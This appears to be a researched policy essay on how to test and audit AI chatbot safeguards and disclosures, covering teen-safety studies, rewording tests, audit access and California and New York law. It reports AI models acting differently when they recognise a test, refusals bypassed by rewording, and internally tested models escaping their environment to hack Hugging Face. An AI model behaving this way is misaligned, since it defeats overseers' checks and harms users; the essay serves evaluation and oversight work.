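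Grok's website never asked for an age. The app asked but accepted any answer, and an adult date of birth gave access to everything, including companions designed for erotic role-play. Grok also ignored users' mentions of high school or their teachers. Its terms of service require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until 18, but the testers found no meaningful check on either requirement.

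The results with Kids Mode on are more damaging, because the product already had the user's age. The mode limited teenagers to ordinary chat, two children's voice features and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Testers could still get sexualised images, and in long conversations Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content.

The group acknowledges that it may have missed some harmful outputs in such a large product. The failures it found are more worrying because it avoided sophisticated ways of tricking the model, which most teenagers wouldn't know.

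Its main findings come without failure rates. Some don't need them, since a single visit is enough to show that a website doesn't ask for an age. But it matters a great deal whether Good Rudi turned explicit in one out of three long conversations or one out of 300. Common Sense Media (2025) has the same problem. It reported that Meta AI's safety systems "regularly fail" teenagers in crisis, but readers can't tell how often that is.

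Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, whose researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten chatbots and ran 18 scenarios about planning violence. The chatbots gave usable help about 75 per cent of the time. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Perplexity helped in every case and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent. To learn whether the stated age made any difference, the researchers would also need to run the same scripts from adult accounts.

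*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of telling a model the user's age. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbot models. Half of the conversations had no system prompt, and the other half had one that said the user was 13 to 17 and explained how to treat a teenager safely. The failure rate was 43.3 per cent without the prompt and 24.9 per cent with it.

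With the prompt, failures that encouraged emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but the models missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time with or without it. A developer that doesn't find out its users' ages therefore probably loses a large benefit for some harms and almost none for others. Mock and colleagues tested the models through interfaces for software developers, so their results don't cover the age checks and filters in consumer apps.

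### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose each conversation has a probability *p* of going wrong, and a tester runs *n* independent conversations. All of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs enough conversations, *n*, that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05, where *p* is the product's failure rate. If the product fails 1 per cent of the time, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298, so the tester needs 299 conversations.

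| True failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that 100 conversations show none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 299 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

A company that announces 100 clean tests has shown little. A product that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass all 100 more than a third of the time, yet it would fail in about 10,000 of a million such conversations. As a rule of thumb, after *n* conversations without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

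The same formula should make readers cautious about screenshots of a chatbot misbehaving. Someone who tries 3,000 times will probably find a failure even in a product that fails once in a thousand conversations. The screenshot refutes a promise that the failure never happens, but it doesn't show that one product is worse than another.

Companies, at least, can run tests with large samples. Contractors for Meta posed as minors on rival chatbots and sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which summarises reporting by WIRED.

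Published failure rates also depend on what the researchers count. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) graded single replies from Character.AI, a companion app, while other studies graded longer exchanges.

| Study | What it tested | What it counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 18 models, through developer interfaces | Failing a safety criterion in any version of a scenario | 43.3%, or 24.9% with the teenage prompt |
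| Liao and colleagues | Six public products, one of them in three versions | Five or more harmful behaviours in a 20-turn conversation | 10.0% to 92.5%, depending on the product |
| *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* | Character.AI | One harmful reply | 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges |

The first rate is higher than the failure rate for single conversations because each scenario had about nine versions on average, and a model failed the scenario if it went wrong in any of them. If nine independent conversations each had a 6 per cent chance of failure, the formula above would give a 43 per cent chance of at least one failure. The versions in the study weren't independent, because many shared the same opening, and their individual failure rates were higher than 6 per cent. In the conversations that compared teenagers who accepted and declined help, for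 example, the models failed about 20 to 24 per cent of the time without the teenage prompt, which is still poor but about half the headline figure.

Liao and colleagues ran 120 conversations with each version of each product. Five or more harmful behaviours occurred in 82.5 per cent of conversations with Grok 4.3 and 10 per cent of those with Claude Sonnet 5. Sampling error can't explain a difference that large. But each combination of product, simulated user and stage of crisis had only ten conversations, so a failure that occurs 10 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any of them.

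Both studies used an AI model as the judge, which adds another source of error. In Mock and colleagues' study, the judge agreed only moderately with clinicians on whether a reply was safe, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, based on 58 gradings. Liao and colleagues used an OpenAI model to grade products that included one of OpenAI's own. Six experts reviewed their definitions of harmful behaviour, but that review doesn't show whether the judge applied them correctly.

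### Near-miss tests

A near-miss test compares how a model responds to a plainly forbidden request and to a reworded version of the same request. It suits policies that ban "clear" intent or name particular items, because such policies can perform perfectly on plainly forbidden requests.

The tester picks a rule from the published policy and writes, say, 100 requests that obviously break it. The tester then writes a second version of each request that asks for the same output without naming the offence. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test check that both versions ask for the same thing. The tester also writes 100 harmless requests on the same subjects, to see whether the model just avoids the topic. The tester sends all the requests to the model in random order, each in a new conversation. Graders look at what the model supplied, because a model can begin with an apology and then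 provide everything the user wanted.

Suppose the model refuses 96 of the 100 plain requests but only 31 of the 100 reworded ones. The difference is 65 percentage points. Treating the two sets as separate random samples, the standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 75 points. Chance can't plausibly account for the gap. The pairs also show that in at least 65 cases, the model refused the plain request and then supplied the same thing under another description.

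This result would be evidence that the model's refusals depend heavily on wording. It would also show that the developer's announcement of a 96 per cent refusal rate, although true, greatly overstates the protection. It wouldn't show that 69 per cent of real harmful requests succeed, because the testers invented the requests and real users may phrase theirs differently.

A developer could reasonably object that the rewording made the requests so ambiguous that a sensible person might have answered them too. The test includes blind readers to address this objection. The developer could also ask how varied the requests were. If the testers reworded each of ten ideas ten times, the results may provide little more information than ten requests would.

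The developer's best defence is that refusing more of the reworded requests would mean wrongly refusing more harmless ones. The harmless set helps test this. Suppose this model wrongly refuses 2 of the 100 harmless requests, while a rival refuses 85 of the reworded requests and only 3 of the harmless ones. The defence then looks weak, though it would be a good one if the same rival refused 40 of the harmless requests.

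The test results don't show that anyone chose the gap. If careless developers produce gaps like this as often as developers who want deniability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the results shouldn't change an auditor's odds that the gap was deliberate. The test is more useful for judging motive if the tester sends the company the results and records the date. Then, if the gap is still there six months later, the company can no longer say it didn't know about it.

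Mock and colleagues ran a close relative of this test. When a chatbot set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued it in two ways: the simulated teenager either accepted the limit or used emotional pressure to keep asking. Without the teenage prompt, pressure raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points for diagnosing mental illness. The comparison measures the effect of persistence rather than wording, but both kinds of test show whether a refusal lasts beyond the first attempt. Like near-miss tests, it can't show much of a drop in a model that hardly ever refuses, so testers should report the refusal rate for plain requests alongside the gap.

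### Testing a promised repair

When a company says it has fixed a problem, a tester can run the same requests before and after the fix, using the same kinds of account and every route into the product. Half the requests should use wording that already appeared in the press. The tester should keep the other half secret, since a company can fix the published examples without fixing much else. Repeating the test a month or two later would show whether a model update has undone the fix.

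Invented numbers show why the secret half is necessary:

| | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests with published wording | 60 | 5 |
| 100 requests with secret wording | 58 | 49 |

A journalist who repeated only the published requests would report that the problem was almost completely fixed. The secret requests show a fall of 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so there may have been no improvement. The tester would need about 480 secret requests in each round to detect a real 9-point change reliably.

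Such a pattern would suggest that the company fixed what the public had complained about. The fix could also be an honest first step, made in a hurry while engineers worked on something better. A later round of tests would help distinguish the two.

Common Sense Media ran an informal version of this test on Grok. It reports that its testers could still make revealing deepfakes fairly easily with a free account on 15 January 2026, the day it says X restricted editing images of real people. That result alone is weak evidence that the restrictions didn't work, because the change may not yet have reached every user on the first day. Journalists and academics found similar images in the following weeks, which is better evidence that the gaps lasted.

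A repair can also move the harm somewhere the tester isn't looking. According to internal Meta documents described in a Reuters investigation, which the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management republished, fraudulent ads fell in Taiwan after it required Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, but Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. A before-and-after test in Taiwan would have recorded a success. Image restrictions that apply only where the images are illegal could have a similar effect, so testers should check at least one place that the repair doesn't cover.

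### When the company expects a check

The same investigation, from December 2025, describes a more serious problem for testers. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public database of ads on its platforms to see how well the company dealt with scams. According to the documents, Meta's staff cleaned up the results of the searches they believed regulators were making, and wrote that they wanted problem ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

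Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the database. He said that fewer scam ads in the database meant fewer on the platforms.

Even if Stone is right about removal, the regulators' measure may have become useless. For example, a platform might carry 10,000 fraudulent ads, of which the regulators' usual searches find 400. If the company deletes those 400, fraud on the platform falls by only 4 per cent, but the searches no longer find any. People who would have seen the deleted ads are better off, but the regulators can no longer use their searches to estimate the other 9,600.

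In the most famous case, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that ran the emissions controls properly during official laboratory tests and much less on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars in ordinary driving, and in 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Meta's conduct was different because deleting a scam ad protects somebody, while Volkswagen's clean laboratory results did nothing for the people breathing the exhaust. In both cases, though, the official check did not measure how the company behaved outside the check.

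A content policy could fail in the same way without any plan to deceive. Engineers tend to work on the failures that critics and regulators have shown them, so performance improves first on familiar tests. Some AI models also behave better when they recognise a likely test, even if nobody at the company arranged this.

Auditors can make their tests hard to distinguish from ordinary use. They can buy access as ordinary customers, without announcing the date, much as EU officials relied on test purchases in their case against the shopping site Temu. They can also draw their requests at random from a large private collection and replace used requests with new ones. If an auditor runs one announced test and one unannounced test of equal difficulty, the difference between the results estimates the effect of advance notice.

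An auditor can also check the company's logs, which contain conversations with real users. The auditor, not the company, should choose which ones to read. A purely random sample may be inefficient, because if 1 per cent of requests are harmful, 1,000 conversations will contain only about ten harmful ones. The auditor can take more from groups where harm is more likely, such as conversations that the filter scored just below its threshold, and then weight the results to match the whole service. Users' conversations are private, so the auditor would need to work with names removed and probably on the company's own systems. The company also needs to preserve the logs before the auditor asks for them.

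If the failure rate in the logs is much higher than in the auditor's tests, either the tests were too easy or the product performs better under test. Even the second explanation wouldn't prove intent, but the gap would give the auditor a reason to ask for the filter's settings and their change history.

### Who does the testing

Campaign groups and regulators can run unannounced tests without the company's cooperation, as Liao and colleagues point out of their own method, and publish whatever they find. But outsiders can test only released products, whereas Meta's own red team tested a chatbot before release. Outsiders also face some legal uncertainty. The Decoder reports that after Meta's contractors posed as minors, Character.AI complained that this broke its terms of service, while Meta called it standard safety testing. The same complaint would apply to a charity that ran such a test.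 Testers also can't simply request the worst material, because creating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, whatever the purpose.

Outsiders need the company's permission or a legal order to see logs, filter settings and internal tests, and permission usually comes with conditions. The most developed examples of such access involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI models, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. These examples concern catastrophic risk from the models themselves, so applying their lessons to content policies goes beyond what they covered.

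*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

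METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this by questioning Claude.

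METR then got much more access, but also more restrictions on what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic provided extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. The company said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. Readers can therefore see how much evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

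The extra access led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a few weeks earlier, argues that METR is too close to the company and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR's later public criticisms of Anthropic are evidence of independent judgement. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic still decides what METR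 may see and redacts what METR publishes.

An auditor that the company chooses, pays and can replace also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the contract, even if nobody mentions this. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company, or by requiring the company to explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for safety controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

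A company could keep the December promise by signing a contract but give the auditor very little to examine. It could also hire a capable auditor in good faith but need several months to agree on access. The contract would help show which had happened, particularly if it specifies who selects the logs and whether the auditor can publish a bad result without the company's approval.

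## What disclosures would make such a line harder to defend?

An auditor's contract covers only what the company agrees to show. A disclosure duty would instead make the company record how it chose a line, and publish or file that record before anything goes wrong. Most developers already publish a usage policy, but it only states where the line is. It doesn't show what contractors actually enforce, which alternatives the company rejected, or how often the safeguard fails.

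The signs of good and bad faith that courts have relied on suggest what other disclosures to ask for. Nobody has tested whether these disclosures would expose deniable lines in AI companies, and a company could comply with each one in form while defeating its purpose.

| Disclosure | What it could reveal | How a company could hollow it out |
|---|---|---|
| Internal standards as well as the public policy | Different accounts inside and outside the company | Publish a tidy version and train contractors from another |
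| The reason for each line | A line that doesn't serve its stated purpose | Give a reason so broad that any line would fit it |
| Stricter and looser options rejected | Rejection of a cheap, tighter option | List only absurd alternatives |
| Errors measured at the chosen threshold | Acceptance of a high failure rate, or a decision not to measure | Count only the harms the filter was built to catch |
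| A dated record of changes | Repairs made only after publicity, or loosening before a launch | Log new features and leave out safety settings |
| Who approved each line | Commercial managers overruling safety staff | Name a committee |
| Recorded dissent | Specific warnings before launch | Discourage staff from objecting in writing |

Rejected options and measured errors are most useful together. Take the voice-cloning filter that scores each recording for its resemblance to a known person. Suppose the company tries three thresholds on 100,000 recordings, of which 1,000 are unauthorised clones, and gets these (invented) results:

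| Threshold | Unauthorised clones stopped | Legitimate customers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 650 | 900 |
| 0.60 | 800 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.80 stops 610 more clones and blocks 890 more customers, about 1.5 customers per clone. Lowering it again to 0.60 stops only 150 more clones and blocks another 3,100 customers, about 21 per clone. A company could use this table to defend a threshold of 0.80, but it would need a good explanation for choosing 0.99. It might explain that many of the customers blocked at 0.80 had lost their voices to illness and depended on the service. An auditor could then ask why the company didn't offer those customers a manual review.

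An error rate is nearly useless unless the company also publishes its internal definition of a violation, because a company that counts only confessed violations will report hardly any misses at any threshold.

A published reason commits the company to a purpose that outsiders would otherwise have to guess. If X had said that its ban on bikini edits was meant to stop people being sexualised without their consent, similar images with other garments would plainly have defeated that aim. If it had said the aim was to comply with local law, critics could have objected to the aim itself.

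Dissent is the hardest item to collect honestly, because employees who expect their messages to appear in court stop putting objections in writing. A company could make objecting more routine by asking every safety reviewer the same written question before a launch and requiring whoever makes the launch decision to answer each objection. This would still fail at a company where objecting hurts people's careers.

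### What developers publish now

The main developers publish quite different things. xAI puts Grok's prompts on GitHub, which keeps dated versions of each file. The prompts are nearly all instructions, so a reader can learn that Grok should assume good intent, but not why xAI chose that presumption or what alternatives it considered.

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, which are also mostly instructions. In January 2026 it added a long constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and is used in training. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, the constitution consists largely of reasons and explains what Claude should weigh up. Anthropic acknowledges there that firm rules make violations easier to identify. A critic of one of Claude's answers can seldom show that it broke a rule, though they can often name a value it served badly.

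OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, falls between the two. It says whose instructions take priority and sets out rules, many with an explanation and sample answers. The samples are particularly useful to a tester because they show where OpenAI thinks the line falls in specific cases. OpenAI also publishes dated versions of the Spec.

None of these documents gives error rates for particular lines or records staff objections. They also aren't the guides that contractors use to grade answers, and Meta's leaked rules showed how much such a guide can add. Willison understood why Meta had kept those rules confidential but wanted AI labs to be more open about such decisions.

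*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* tries to measure such openness by scoring developers out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition used new indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

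xAI scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The item-by-item results in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which covers Grok 3, are more informative than the total. xAI earned points for publishing its system prompt, its list of prohibited uses, its methods of enforcement and a change log. It earned none for stating what the model itself must refuse, whether its safeguards work, its risk thresholds, how often it enforces its policy, who reviews a model before release or how it protects whistleblowers. The missing items are mostly the ones that would help an auditor judge good faith. xAI has since published model cards with refusal rates and, for a time, numerical limits for release, so the report understates what it disclosed later.

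A disclosure can also easily earn a point on the index without revealing much. xAI got its change-log point for an entry about a new search feature for software developers. A company could earn the point for reporting how well its safeguards work by declaring that it had none. Such scoring makes sense for an index of transparency, but a high score doesn't mean a company draws its lines well. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) notes that the index team wrote the reports for xAI and Anthropic, because only seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own.

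### The missing line in Grok's prompt history

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the account said that xAI had run experiments on the prompt to find the wording responsible. It blamed three passages, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". It said these passages had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread and to set aside its core values to keep users engaged.

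But that passage did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so someone may have forgotten to copy a change that ran only briefly, or may have chosen not to publish it. The public history doesn't show which, because either would leave the same gap. Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. xAI could then no longer explain a gap as someone forgetting to copy a change.

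The episode still counts in favour of publishing prompts. Nobody could have noticed a missing line if xAI had published no history at all.

It also shows why a change record should name who approved each change. Willison quotes a deleted post by Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, about an earlier incident in which an employee had altered the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". If one person can change a safety line alone, the line is weak evidence of what the company intended. The same blog post also gives auditors reason to be cautious about inferring concealment. A user had reported that a more expensive version of Grok refused to reveal its prompt, but Willison soon added that a display bug might explain it.

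Even a complete and accurate prompt is weak evidence of what a model will do. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) draw on their own research to argue that a prompt's effect varies with its phrasing and formatting, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards present, and can differ even between models of the same family. They warn that a regulator who approves prompts may end up certifying what a developer intended instead of what its model does. A developer could also write a prompt to please the regulator, then use further training to make the model behave differently.

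Neumann and colleagues would keep prompt records but require them to include each version, the reason for each change, the settings in which it ran and the people who approved it. They would add tests for unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, repeated after every update. Their warning matters most to someone certifying that a model is safe. An auditor who wants to know why a line is where it is can still use evidence of intent, provided the published prompt is the one the company actually ran.

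### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these disclosures a legal duty. Its core section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the internal governance that puts these processes into practice.

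A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI's June 2026 framework moved the main trigger for heightened safeguards from foreseeable risk towards demonstrated intent, which looks like a material change. If it was, xAI had to publish its justification by 30 July, and an auditor could begin by asking for it.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It excuses such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone doesn't excuse a careless claim. A company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so investigators can still ask for the original during that time.

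Most content-policy lines fall outside these requirements. Under the definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers in separate conversations would not qualify, and neither would the sexualised images on X. The Act also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. xAI gave itself a similar exemption in its framework.

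One provision does apply to ordinary content rules. It requires developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on using a new model, which covers the public usage policy but not the internal standards.

Legislators weakened the bill late in its passage. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. They also made assessments of models used only inside a company confidential. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's brief, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement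 would depend on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

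California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 addresses similar conduct, but the complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The most prominent case about an AI developer's safety statements therefore doesn't rest mainly on the disclosure law written for such statements. No court has ruled on these allegations.

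California has since tried to address the lack of checking. Two laws signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and create a public register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2029 to set up the register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard.

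### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Large developers must register with a new state office by that date and help pay for oversight. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), all developers covered by the Act must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. California generally allows 15 days.

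Like SB 53, the RAISE Act covers false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The higher penalty for repeat violations suits creative compliance fairly well, because a company that wants the harm to continue is more likely than a careless one to break the law again.

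New York is also slowly hiring people to enforce the Act. The oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit and was still recruiting for it.

### Employees who know about the line

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures, especially dissent. SB 53 lets them report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the Act.

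SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this to late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Excluding contractors matters a great deal for content policies, because contractors often grade answers against the internal standards. SB 53 would not have protected a contractor who reported Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children, both because the contractor wasn't an employee and because the harm wasn't catastrophic in the Act's sense. An employee might have had some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected illegal conduct of any kind.

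In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited workers at AI companies and others to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, which accepts anonymous reports (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity protects contractors as well as employees, but it is less useful when few people could have made the report, such as when it describes a meeting that only four people attended.

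### Duties that companies can decide don't apply

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, and many of the harms it addresses fall outside SB 53. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* sets out the law's main duties, in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might think otherwise, remind minors of this every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep certain explicit content from minors.

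As enacted in 2025, the law also requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. California passed further chatbot laws in September 2026, including limits on session length, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

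A count of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two services each have 10,000 users in crisis. One detects and refers 8,000 of them, and the other, which acts only when it is very certain, refers 500. A casual reader of their reports might conclude that the second service had healthier users. To judge each service's threshold for acting, the state would also need an estimate of how many users in crisis the service missed.

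An operator can also conclude that it has nothing to report. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes customer service bots, some video game features and common voice assistants. A company with a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users could argue that the assistant is a companion chatbot or that it isn't.

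New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions. They must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. But employers judge for themselves whether a tool plays a large enough part in their decisions to count. An employer whose recruiter weighs the software's score alongside other factors can conclude that the law does not apply.

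Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers without them didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. When a report is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had one of these reasons, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

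The city did little better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Tax authorities deal with a similar problem by requiring a nil return, a form on which a taxpayer declares that it owes nothing. Regulators could likewise require an AI company to file a signed statement explaining why a disclosure rule does not apply to its product. A false statement would itself be a breach, and regulators would have a list of companies to check. AI developers should be easier to check than the employers covered by the hiring law, because there are far fewer developers.

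### Objections, and the case for confidential filing

Disclosure can help people who want to misuse a model. If xAI had published that some of its filters looked for words such as "child", more users would have known which words to avoid. Word lists, exact thresholds and worked examples of borderline requests would help an attacker considerably, while the reason for a line, the name of the executive who approved it and the date of a change would hardly help at all. An overall error rate would also give away little, but if a published figure showed that a filter fails in a particular language, attackers would know which language to use.

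Disclosure rules can also punish candid companies. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to say nothing about it. OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection. It disclosed the July attack without a legal duty to, and California's complaint cites its admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state portrays OpenAI as less candid, saying it answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. Still, other developers will have noticed that the state used OpenAI's admission against it.

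Compulsory disclosure weakens this objection, because a company can't gain an advantage by staying silent if every competitor must report the same figures. But companies would still have a reason not to measure failures. A rule would have to require measurement as well as reporting, and penalise concealing a failure rate much more heavily than having a high one.

The most serious objection is that disclosure becomes an empty formality. Waldman found audits and paper trails passing for privacy protection, and AI developers could easily produce dissent forms that never record any dissent. The best defence is to ask for statements that somebody can later prove wrong, rather than general commitments to safety. For instance, a developer could predict before launch that its image filter will miss no more than 10 per cent of sexualised edits of real people, and an auditor could test the prediction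 three months later with secret requests.

Companies could partly meet each objection by filing the full record confidentially with a regulator and publishing a shorter version. Attackers wouldn't see the thresholds, and a frank estimate of failures wouldn't immediately become a headline. SB 53 already does this on a small scale by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Very large platforms in the EU also submit their systemic risk assessments to regulators. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have, so that a company's filing in one state could inform the others.

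If a company files before launch, the regulator already has a dated record of its reasons, the options it rejected and the errors it measured. The company then can't wait until it knows which harm became a scandal and write minutes that make its earlier choice look careful. It could still write the original record with a future court in mind, but it would have to guess which of its many lines would fail.

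Confidential filing also shifts checking from the public to a few officials. Outsiders noticed the line missing from Grok's prompt history because they could read the history. If xAI had filed that history only with a state office that had one full-time employee, probably nobody would have noticed.

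## How have purpose-based tests worked in tax, accounting and corporate law?

Even a regulator with a complete record of a developer's reasons needs a standard for judging them. One option is a purpose test, under which the regulator judges whether conduct serves a rule's aim as well as whether it fits the wording. British judges, accounting regulators and tax officials have each tried one since the 1980s, and US prosecutors apply something similar to companies' compliance programmes. These tests have stopped some schemes, but officials have often been reluctant to use them, and advisers have found ways to satisfy the letter of the tests while defeating their purpose.

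### Ramsay and the circular scheme

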